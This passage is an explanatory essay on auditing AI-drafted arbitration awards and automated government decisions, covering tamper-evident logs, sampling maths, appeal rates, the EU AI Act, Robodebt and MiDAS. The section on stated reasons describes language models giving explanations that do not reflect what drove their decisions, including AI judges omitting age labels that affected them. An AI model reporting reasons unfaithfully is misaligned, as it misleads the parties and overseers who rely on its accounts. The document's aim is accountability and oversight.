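| 16 March, 09:01 | Software retrieves sources | Contract clauses 4 and 7, photographs 1 to 4, two earlier awards |
| 16 March, 09:03 | Software writes a draft | Complete draft awarding the builder $8,000 |
| 17 March, 14:10 | Arbitrator opens the draft | 11 minutes on the draft, 20 seconds on photograph 2 |
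| 17 March, 14:21 | Arbitrator edits | Two spelling corrections |
| 17 March, 14:22 | Arbitrator signs | Final award of $8,000 |

The list of retrieved sources would help the homeowner most. The software never retrieved photographs 5 and 6, so if those show damp plaster under the tiles, she knows what went wrong. The instructions matter too, because if the provider told the software to discount undated photographs, she was affected by a policy that applied to everyone rather than a judgement about her evidence.

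The recorded time is weaker evidence, because the arbitrator may have read the file on paper or left the draft open while away. A single 11-minute review is a reason to ask questions, but a pattern of 11-minute reviews across 100 awards would be a much stronger reason.

An auditor may also want to rerun the case, which requires the same version of the model. The supplier may have withdrawn that version, but a provider that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy. Even with the same version, the auditor should run the case several times, because the model can give different answers to the same question.

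Arbitrators have a fair objection to such detailed logs. They traditionally keep their drafts private so that they can change their minds freely, and they may revise less if they expect the losing party to read every deleted sentence. A reasonable compromise would be to give the parties the software version, instructions and sources automatically, and to seal the draft, edits and timings until a court or auditor needs them.

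### Protecting the log with hashes

The provider keeps the log, even though the log might embarrass it. It can use hashes to show that nobody has altered the entries. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same code, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and with a modern method nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same code.

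1. The software computes a hash of the first entry, the builder's filing.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes a hash of the second entry as a whole.
3. It does the same for every new entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. When the arbitrator signs, the provider emails the last hash to both parties.
5. In a later dispute, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the stored log and compares the last one with the parties' copy.

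If someone at the provider changes 11 minutes to 61, the hash of that entry and every later hash change, so the last one no longer matches the code emailed to the homeowner. The provider could recompute the whole chain, but it cannot change the code in the homeowner's inbox. Arnone and Giacalone would put timestamps and integrity checks for crypto-asset disputes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In a dispute about tiles, the email is enough to serve the same purpose.

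A log entry can be false and still have a valid hash. The provider's log also does not record whether an arbitrator pasted the case file into a chatbot on a private phone.

### Stated reasons and checkable citations

The log records the reasons given in the draft, but those may not be what led to the result. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text likely to follow what came before, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the computation behind the decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that a system denying someone a benefit could cite factors that did not determine the outcome, or evidence not in the file. In an earlier experiment, AI judges almost never mentioned the age labels that had affected their judgments.

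An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it rests on. Suppose the draft rejects the homeowner's complaint because she made it too late. The auditor moves the complaint to an earlier date and runs the file again several times. If the builder still wins the full amount every time, lateness alone did not decide the case. The stated reason could still be true, because a second reason might have been enough on its own.

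Citations are much easier to check, because anyone can open clause 7 of the contract and see whether it sets a deadline for complaints. A correct citation does not show what caused the decision either, but the homeowner mostly needs to know whether the law and the evidence support the result. Linna and Linna hold that the public, and the parties through appeal courts, must be able to scrutinise every step of a legal decision. Citations let them do much of this without understanding the model.

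The cause of a decision matters more when the worry is bias. Software biased towards companies could support each decision with respectable evidence and correct citations, and only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the pattern.

### How many decisions to sample

To audit a whole system, the auditor picks decisions at random and has qualified people decide them again. If 2 percent of all decisions are wrong, each one picked has a 98 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all *n* of them are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs:

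1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

That means 149 cases. Rarer errors take more:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of cases to read. At two hours a file, 149 cases take about 300 hours, which a court with 10,000 disputes a year could probably manage. Having fewer cases reduces the work less than small providers might hope. If a provider has issued only 200 awards and four are wrong, the auditor still has to read 105 of them.

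Estimating an error rate also takes more cases than finding one error. An auditor who wants to estimate a 2 percent error rate to within one percentage point needs about 750 cases. If all 149 decisions in a sample are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 2 percent, but nearly 200 in 10,000 decisions could still be wrong. This assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong decision. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 299 cases for the same confidence, because a 2 percent error rate would then produce detectable errors in only 1 percent of decisions.

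The auditor has to choose the 149 files, because a provider that chooses them itself can leave out the awkward ones. The sample should also include cases that nobody appealed.

### Comparing groups and testing updates

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose 5 percent of parties file by hand and the software gets 10 percent of their cases wrong. A sample of 149 cases would contain about seven handwritten files, and the chance that at least one of those seven was wrongly decided would be only 52 percent. A separate sample of 29 handwritten files would raise that chance to 95 percent.

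Auditors can also compare outcomes without re-deciding any cases, for example by checking how often people win with and without a lawyer. If the true rates are 60 and 50 percent, they need nearly 400 decisions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even a large difference may have an innocent explanation, such as lawyers turning away weak claims.

Matched testers avoid that problem. Kun describes discrimination studies in which two people who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers repeat this many times. An auditor could similarly submit pairs of invented disputes that differ in one respect, perhaps even through the AAA's Resolution Simulator if its terms of use allow it. This would show the software's tendencies, but not what arbitrators do with its drafts.

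All these results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Caputo proposes that a government agency should have to give notice, update its records and explain the expected effect whenever an update significantly changes outcomes, reasoning or the treatment of particular groups. To check for changed outcomes, a provider could run the old and new versions on the same 500 closed disputes. Even if both versions find for the claimant in 300, the update could have changed 60 results, with 30 claimants who had won now losing and 30 who had lost now winning. The provider then has to compare that number with how many results change when the old version is rerun. If about 55 change, the update made little difference, but if only 10 change, it had a large effect.

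### Deference to audit

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Judges who review agency decisions can't assess the models themselves, and an agency's explanation may show only that it "can tell a good story", as Caputo puts it. He thinks judges should ask whether the agency audited its AI.

Caputo calls this proposal "deference to audit". An agency would have to document the system, measure its performance, try to make it fail, monitor it in use and log every change, and someone independent would verify this. The court would then presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo wants audit units inside agencies, outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a central office for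 the systems with the greatest impact.

The proposal gives agencies a reason to look for errors before anyone sues, and one evaluation can support thousands of decisions. Its main weakness is that an audit covers the whole system, while the person in court is challenging a single decision. A system that wrongly decides 200 of every 10,000 cases might still pass a demanding audit. Each person affected could search the technical file for a flaw, but someone with $8,000 at stake can't pay an expert to do that. The presumption should therefore cover only the system's general reliability, and the judge should still check whether the evidence in the case supports the result.

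Audits can also become a formality. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that New York City's bias audit rules secured compliance with the procedure but left remedies to other mechanisms. The paper's own study of North Carolina found that the state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, under a document that expressly creates no enforceable right. A person there could be entitled to notice on paper but have no way to demand it. Deference to audits would avoid this problem only if a failed audit had consequences, such as losing the presumption in every pending case.

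### Confidential awards and hidden AI use

Outsiders can sample a court's published judgments, but they can't sample most arbitration awards because those are private. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025), in *Clashing Frameworks*, expect confidentiality to make it hard even for regulators to establish how arbitrators use AI. An arbitration provider could get most of the benefit of an audit and preserve privacy if its rules let an independent auditor read files under a duty of secrecy and publish only totals, such as three wrong awards in a sample of 149. For suppliers that treat their software as a trade secret, Caputo suggests a protective order that lets experts examine the software but forbids them to share the details.

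An auditor first has to know that there is an AI system to examine. Kun summarises a review of 435 audit tools that lists this as the first of seven stages. In arbitration, it may be the hardest. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira point out that an arbitrator's use of AI for research or drafting may not be evident from the award or the case record. If the arbitrator in the Quebec case had delegated just as much to AI but cited real sources instead of invented ones, the care home would probably have had no case.

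Even obvious errors in a judgment may not establish whether a judge used AI. In July 2026 a South African court considered a judgment about whether two children should stay at their private school. The judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that did not exist. Milo (2026) reports in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that Justice Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it.

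Courts therefore discover delegation mainly when people are careless with it. As models invent fewer sources, such scandals could become rarer while delegation becomes more common. California's ban on delegation by arbitrators will be hard to enforce for the same reason.

Milo, a South African lawyer, was involved in an earlier version of this dispute. In 1999, as a trainee assisting an arbitrator, he wrote the first draft of an award under the arbitrator's directions. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's itemised bill and challenged the award in court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role, and it held that the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment".

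An itemised bill does not show whether an arbitrator used a chatbot. Arbitration providers could instead require arbitrators to sign a statement with each award that lists the AI tools they used and what they used them for. Some arbitrators might lie, but a false statement would give the losing party a clearer basis for complaint than a suspicion about the award's writing style.

The loser would still have to persuade a court that the use of AI mattered. John LaPaglia's petition against Valve, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, relied on a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court set aside an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel, even though nobody could determine whether he had influenced the other arbitrators. If judges treated AI like the impostor, a loser would have to prove only that AI took part in the decision. But David Horton told Bloomberg Government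 that he doubts an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

### The arbitrator, the institution and the supplier

Even if the homeowner can prove from the log that the software overlooked two photographs and the arbitrator never opened them, she may have nobody to sue.

Arbitrators' immunity is justified because without it every loser could retry the case by suing the arbitrator. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira raise the possibility that an arbitrator who misuses AI could be liable for breaching the implied terms of the appointment, but professional discipline is more realistic. Justice Opperman had her judgment sent to South Africa's Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate the acting judge for misconduct. An arbitration body could similarly withhold an arbitrator's fee or remove the arbitrator from its list.

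Arbitration bodies usually have immunity too, but the case for it is weaker. Immunity lets a person decide a case without fear of being sued by the loser, but an arbitration body chooses, tests and updates its software before the case begins, much as any business chooses its equipment. A court could keep immunity for the decision and still allow a claim over a badly tested tool, though it is unclear whether American courts would.

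The homeowner has no contract with the model's supplier. The supplier can blame the provider's instructions, the provider can blame the model, and the arbitrator can blame the draft. A good log would help narrow down where the error occurred. If the photographs never reached the model, the fault lies in the retrieval step, which the provider usually sets up. If the model received them and described dry plaster, the fault is more likely to be the supplier's.

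The institution is best placed to answer first for the tool because it chose it, holds the log, and can stop using it in every case at once. Unlike a homeowner, it can also negotiate with the supplier for compensation and the right to audit. At a minimum, it should refund the fee and pay for a new decision whenever its log shows that the software dropped evidence. A court that uses AI should accept the same responsibility, and Caputo would require every agency to name the officials who own the system and can authorise changes to it.

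### Customers who come back

A provider that has to pay for its mistakes will try to avoid them, but it may try harder to avoid those that hurt its repeat customers. Suppose a building company names one arbitration provider in all its contracts and brings 500 disputes a year at $2,500 each, worth $1.25 million a year to the provider. If the company loses too often, it can name a competitor in next year's contracts. A homeowner on the other side of one of these disputes will probably never use the provider again, whatever she thinks of it.

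Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration is biased towards employers, according to Bloomberg Government. The AAA expects its AI tool to eventually expand into consumer and employment cases.

A provider's software can end up favoring companies even if the provider doesn't cheat. Suppose the provider tests two equally accurate versions, but one finds for companies in three more cases out of every 100. Over 500 disputes of $8,000 each, the difference is 15 cases and $120,000. A manager who picks the version that drew fewer complaints from the provider's customers in trials could choose the one that favors companies without noticing. Human arbitrators would produce the same effect only if many of them leaned the same way.

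Bias is also easier to find in software because an auditor can run the same closed files through both versions of it, which is impossible with arbitrators. But an auditor whom the provider can replace has an incentive to please the provider, so a court or regulator should appoint the auditor. California already requires companies that administer consumer arbitrations to publish who won and how often the business had used them before. If they also had to publish the software version, outsiders could see whether businesses started winning more often after an update.

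Public courts don't depend on returning customers, but their software suppliers depend on the courts to renew their contracts. A supplier may therefore care more about how many cases the court closes than about people who wrongly lost and did not complain.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory. It places the strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Arbitration is covered because its outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

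The Commission was still consulting on its guidelines in May 2026, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show, although the Act had set a deadline of February. Its help desk for the Act gives more specific examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*:

| What the software does for a court | Classification |
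|---|---|
| Searches evidence or builds a timeline without evaluating it | Outside the high-risk category |
| Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, even if staff review the recommendation |
| Improves the wording of a judge's own text | Exempt |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt |
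| Drafts a small-claims decision or a payment order | High-risk |

A supplier cannot gain an exemption by splitting a product into harmless parts. Software that only extracts facts and groups similar cases could be exempt, but if it also suggests text for the decision based on earlier outcomes, the Commission assesses the system as a whole. Germany's OLGA, which extracts facts, groups appeals and fills in the judges' template, could be close to the limit of the exemption.

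These categories favour AI that checks a judge's work over AI that does the work first. That seems right, since reviewers are more likely to miss an error after they have seen the machine's answer. The treatment of timelines is less convincing, because a timeline can leave out something crucial just as a summary can.

Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation, register the system and keep its automatic logs. Courts and arbitrators that use these systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep the logs they control. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which is long enough for most challenges to a single award. But a pattern of undervaluing defective tiles could take years to emerge, so a provider that takes auditing seriously should keep logs longer.

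People affected by a decision will also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in it. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira conclude that arbitrators will have to disclose their use of high-risk systems. An arbitrator who uses a general chatbot to decide a case might have some of a supplier's duties, which one person could hardly fulfil.

Recital 61 of the Act, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". This favours positions that keep a person in charge of it, but a recital guides how a law is interpreted and does not impose a ban by itself.

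A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the Act uses the lower of the two limits, so an arbitrator who counts as one and earns €200,000 a year would face a fine of at most €6,000. Fines are therefore less likely to ruin individual arbitrators than Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira fear. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a regulator that cannot see a confidential case is unlikely to find a violation.

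They also argue for exempting commercial arbitration, where well-advised companies design their own procedure and can look after themselves, while keeping consumer cases under the Act. That is persuasive for two multinationals with large legal departments, and it would protect the homeowner. But a small shop in a dispute with the platform it sells through is also a commercial party, and it would lose the Act's protection.

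None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for courts and dispute resolution. The amendment also clarifies the scope of a grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A tool that a court buys in early 2027 could escape the duties for some time after they begin, unless its supplier significantly changes the design. The court can still demand logs, test results and a right to audit in the purchase contract, and it has the most bargaining power before signing.

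## Whether wrong decisions are appealed and undone

An audit can show that a court's software gets 5 percent of its cases wrong, but it doesn't return anybody's money. A wrong decision usually stands until the person who lost challenges it and wins. The number of errors that survive is:

errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share of wronged parties who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

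Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. If 10 percent of the people it wronged appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, judges correct 40 decisions:

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) = 460

If half of the wronged parties appeal, 300 wrong decisions stand. Here are some other combinations (all of them invented):

| Wronged parties who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Wrong decisions left |
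|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 460 |
| 10% | 100% | 450 |
| 20% | 80% | 420 |
| 50% | 80% | 300 |
| 90% | 80% | 140 |

If 5 percent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, 10 percent of the wronged parties appeal, and appeal judges recognise four wrong decisions in five, 460 errors remain. Perfect appeal judges would help only ten more people, while persuading another tenth of the wronged parties to appeal would help 40 more. Cutting the error rate to 4 percent would do more than either, leaving 368 errors even if the appeal rate stayed at 10 percent.

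Appeals also create errors, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the losers in 5 percent of the 9,500 correctly decided cases appeal too, and judges wrongly reverse a tenth of those decisions. That adds about 48 new errors, more than the 40 that the other appeals corrected. An appeal from software to a person is therefore worthwhile only if the person is clearly more accurate than the software on appealed cases.

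### Health insurance denials in the United States

AI arbitration is too new to have an appeal rate, so the best figures come from other systems that make millions of decisions. One is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health coverage that Americans get mainly from age 65. The insurers must approve many treatments before the patient receives them, a requirement called prior authorization. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate its decisions from those made by staff or simpler software. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to a refusal, but only weak evidence of how accurate AI is.

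Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, which comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9 percent of all denials.

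KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. This figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful. Insurers also don't have to publish how many people appealed, so 2024 is the latest year for which anyone can calculate the formula.

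The rates vary greatly with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from federal inspectors for patients leaving hospital; the last column multiplies the two before it:

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
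| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Only 36 percent of patients appealed when insurers refused them a stay in a long-term care hospital, although many were seriously ill and a stay cost Medicare $43,000 on average in 2023. A court should not expect half of the people who lose $300 disputes to appeal, since they have much less at stake.

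### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, processed half of the nursing facility requests. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its appealed denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm naviHealth used was wrong 90 percent of the time. They based that figure on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions.

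Even if the appeal figures were exactly right, they would not support an error rate of 90 percent, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lost. Suppose 10,000 people lose, 1,000 of them appeal and 800 win, and the appeal judges are always right. Anywhere from 8 to 98 percent of the 10,000 original decisions could then have been wrong. The figure is 8 percent if everyone with a good case appealed, 80 percent if the people who appealed were typical of all the losers, and 98 percent if all 9,000 people who did not appeal had good cases.

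HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. Billing experts reread the files and excluded ineligible ones, and doctors checked the medical questions. The inspectors estimated that 13 percent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules and would probably have been approved under the traditional public programme. An earlier study by the same office had found that insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The difference in years can hardly explain such a large gap.

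Denials are often reversed on appeal partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some also send a document that was missing from the original file, so the insurer may have been right to refuse at first. An insurer may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. If it upholds a Medicare Advantage denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at first appeals. In two other programmes, which lack automatic outside review, insurers reversed only 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67 percent in Medicare Advantage. Courts could similarly send some rejected appeals to a second judge automatically.

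The 13 percent figure also allows a rough estimate of how many wrong denials are never reversed. In 2018 insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, just under 6 percent. If the same 13 percent of that year's denials were wrong, more than half of the wrong ones stood, even assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake.

Appeals can still prove that a system is worse than its provider promised. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns content moderation, treats reversals as a minimum count of errors. If a provider promises that at most 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and judges correctly reverse 800, those reversals prove, without sampling, that the provider broke its promise. But 40 reversals would not show that the provider had kept it.

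A court can learn more by combining appeals with a random audit. Suppose auditors reread 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions and find 50 wrong, four of which judges had already reversed on appeal. Appeals therefore corrected about 8 percent of the errors in this sample, so if judges reversed 40 decisions in total, there were probably about 500 errors. Because the overlap is only four cases, the total could plausibly be from 200 to 1,800. The court should therefore rely mostly on the audit to estimate the total and use the overlap to see whether wronged people are appealing. To do this, it needs appeal and audit records that it can match case by case. The US Department of Labor has kept equivalent records on denied claims since 2001.

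### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. Article 20 requires the platform to reconsider its decision, and Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms automate much of their moderation, but the appeal figures again combine decisions made by software with those made by people.

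Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. According to a 2024 commentary on Verfassungsblog, this seems to let staff supervise the process at a high level without examining every complaint. If so, one program could decide a user's appeal against another program's decision. That would be an even weaker safeguard than the human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR, and much weaker than a fresh review.

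Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the Act's first two years and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 39.1 percent of them. The rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube and 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate, but it has the same weakness as the insurers' figures. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes than SHEIN, receives more hopeless complaints, or is more reluctant to admit that it was wrong.

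The complaints are also a small fraction of all decisions, at about seven per 100. This ratio is only a rough guide because Maynard's total covers a different set of platforms from the decision data. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms had filed for the same six months. They also found problems with the data from all eight.

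Hardly anyone continues to the second stage. Users brought 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Many people probably don't know the procedure exists, and for others the decision would come too late. A dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, and a post about this weekend's demonstration is of little use by then. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the law makes the procedure free or nearly free for users.

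Maynard reports that users won 85.5 percent of the disputes that these bodies decided. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation than bad moderation. This body made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform sent nothing, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Reviewers saw the content and sided with the user | 1,714 | 17% |
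| Reviewers saw the content and sided with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88 percent of all decisions but only 59 percent of those in which somebody reviewed the content. For suspended accounts, where platforms rarely supplied the content, users won only about a third of the cases that somebody could review. A platform that doesn't respond loses, as a defendant might in court, but it can carry on as before because the dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement.

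Some platforms do act on the decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 percent of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13 percent. Users got what they had asked for in 69 percent of cases at TikTok and less than 7 percent at Meta.

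Where the loser of an appeal can ignore the result, the formula therefore also needs to include the share of rulings that are carried out. In the example with 500 wrong decisions, appeals succeed in 40 cases. If the provider carries out only 13 percent of those rulings, about five wrong decisions are undone and about 495 remain in effect.

### How little a court can do about an award

American arbitration has the opposite problem, because courts will enforce an award but will hardly ever reconsider it. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set one aside on four grounds, which Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify 'Manifest Disregard' as a Standard* (2026) sets out:

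- A party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
- The arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
- The arbitrator committed misconduct that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence.
- The arbitrator exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that there is no final and definite award.

The third ground is probably the most promising for the homeowner with the loose tiles, if the log shows that the software never retrieved two of her photographs. She could argue that the arbitrator in effect refused to hear evidence. But the arbitrator accepted the photographs into the file, and a court might well conclude that overlooking evidence is an ordinary mistake, when the Supreme Court has held that even "grave error" is not enough to overturn an award.

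Some federal courts recognise a further ground called manifest disregard of the law, while others reject it. One court used it in 2025 to cancel a $5 million award to Robert Zeidman, who had entered a contest to disprove data about the 2020 election, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in January 2026. In California's federal courts, the loser has to show that the arbitrator "understood and correctly stated the law" and then disregarded it. If an AI draft misstates the law and the arbitrator signs it without noticing, the arbitrator has not knowingly disregarded the law, so careless review could perversely protect the award from this challenge.

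*Hall Street* also bars parties from writing a broader appeal to the courts into their contract under the federal Act. In that case, a landlord and the toy company Mattel had agreed that a judge could correct the arbitrator's legal errors. The arbitrator first ruled for Mattel, but ruled for the landlord after a judge found a legal error and sent the case back. The Supreme Court later held that the Act did not allow the parties to agree to this wider review.

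State law can allow broader review. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV* (2008) that parties can have state courts review an award for legal error if their contract explicitly provides for it. That review could correct a misread statute, but not a factual error such as a misread photograph.

The parties can also agree to an appeal within arbitration. Under optional rules that the American Arbitration Association introduced in 2013, a second panel of arbitrators can correct serious legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact. The filing fee was $6,000 when the rules came out, and the parties also had to pay the arbitrators, so the procedure suits a dispute over millions but not one over an $8,000 invoice. A provider of AI-drafted awards could offer a much simpler appeal in which one new arbitrator reads the file for two hours, which would cost $1,000 at $500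 an hour.

Time limits are another obstacle. The federal Act gives a party three months to give notice of a challenge. A homeowner who learned two years after her award that the software had undervalued defective tiling in hundreds of awards, including hers, would almost certainly be too late.

### Robodebt

In each of two government programmes, software repeated one fault across thousands of cases. Both programmes used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide that people owed the state money.

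The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It began testing the scheme in 2015 and automated it on a large scale in 2016. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year. The software divided the annual income evenly over 26 periods and compared the result with what the person had reported.

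Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 every two weeks. Unless she could produce payslips or bank records, sometimes from years earlier, it could calculate that she had been overpaid. Averaging could be right for someone with a steady wage, which people on benefits often don't have.

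Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled five times that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not contest his rulings, but it applied them only to the people concerned and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem could not easily find out that the argument had succeeded.

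The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. The government had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

According to the court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 on average for each person who had paid. After a royal commission uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

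Refunds could not undo all the harm. Many people waited years for their money, and some dealt with debt collectors in the meantime. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. The program compared what workers and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's income evenly over a period of uneven work. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker had stopped checking after finding a job. If the worker did not answer within ten days, the program could automatically find that they had committed fraud.

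The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits. A worker accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Workers had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state took the money.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after workers had sued. It later reviewed nearly 63,000 cases, with results that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018:

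| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

(The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automatic findings.) Cases with some human involvement had about half the error rate, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, nearly 10,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud after a person had been involved.

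Michigan refunded about $21 million. By then, some of the people it had accused had filed for bankruptcy, and a refund did not restore their credit. Those who wanted compensation had to sue, and the state argued for years that they had no right to. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the lawsuit began.

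In both programmes the state made the accusation, decided whether it was true and collected the money. A court that uses AI in disputes between builders and homeowners has one advantage, which is that it gains nothing if the builder wins. But its wrong decisions would be harder to undo. Australia and Michigan could refund money they had collected, whereas a court would have to recover it from thousands of builders, some of whom would have spent it or closed their businesses.

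### Keeping the money where it is

A wrong decision is easiest to undo before any money is paid. California already suspends enforcement of a small claims judgment until the time for an appeal has passed. If the homeowner has 30 days to appeal, the builder loses about $66 in interest on his $8,000 at 10 percent a year, though a court can add that interest to the judgment. His greater risk is that she spends the money or moves it out of reach. A delay also doesn't help people who don't know about the decision, like many of the workers in Michigan.

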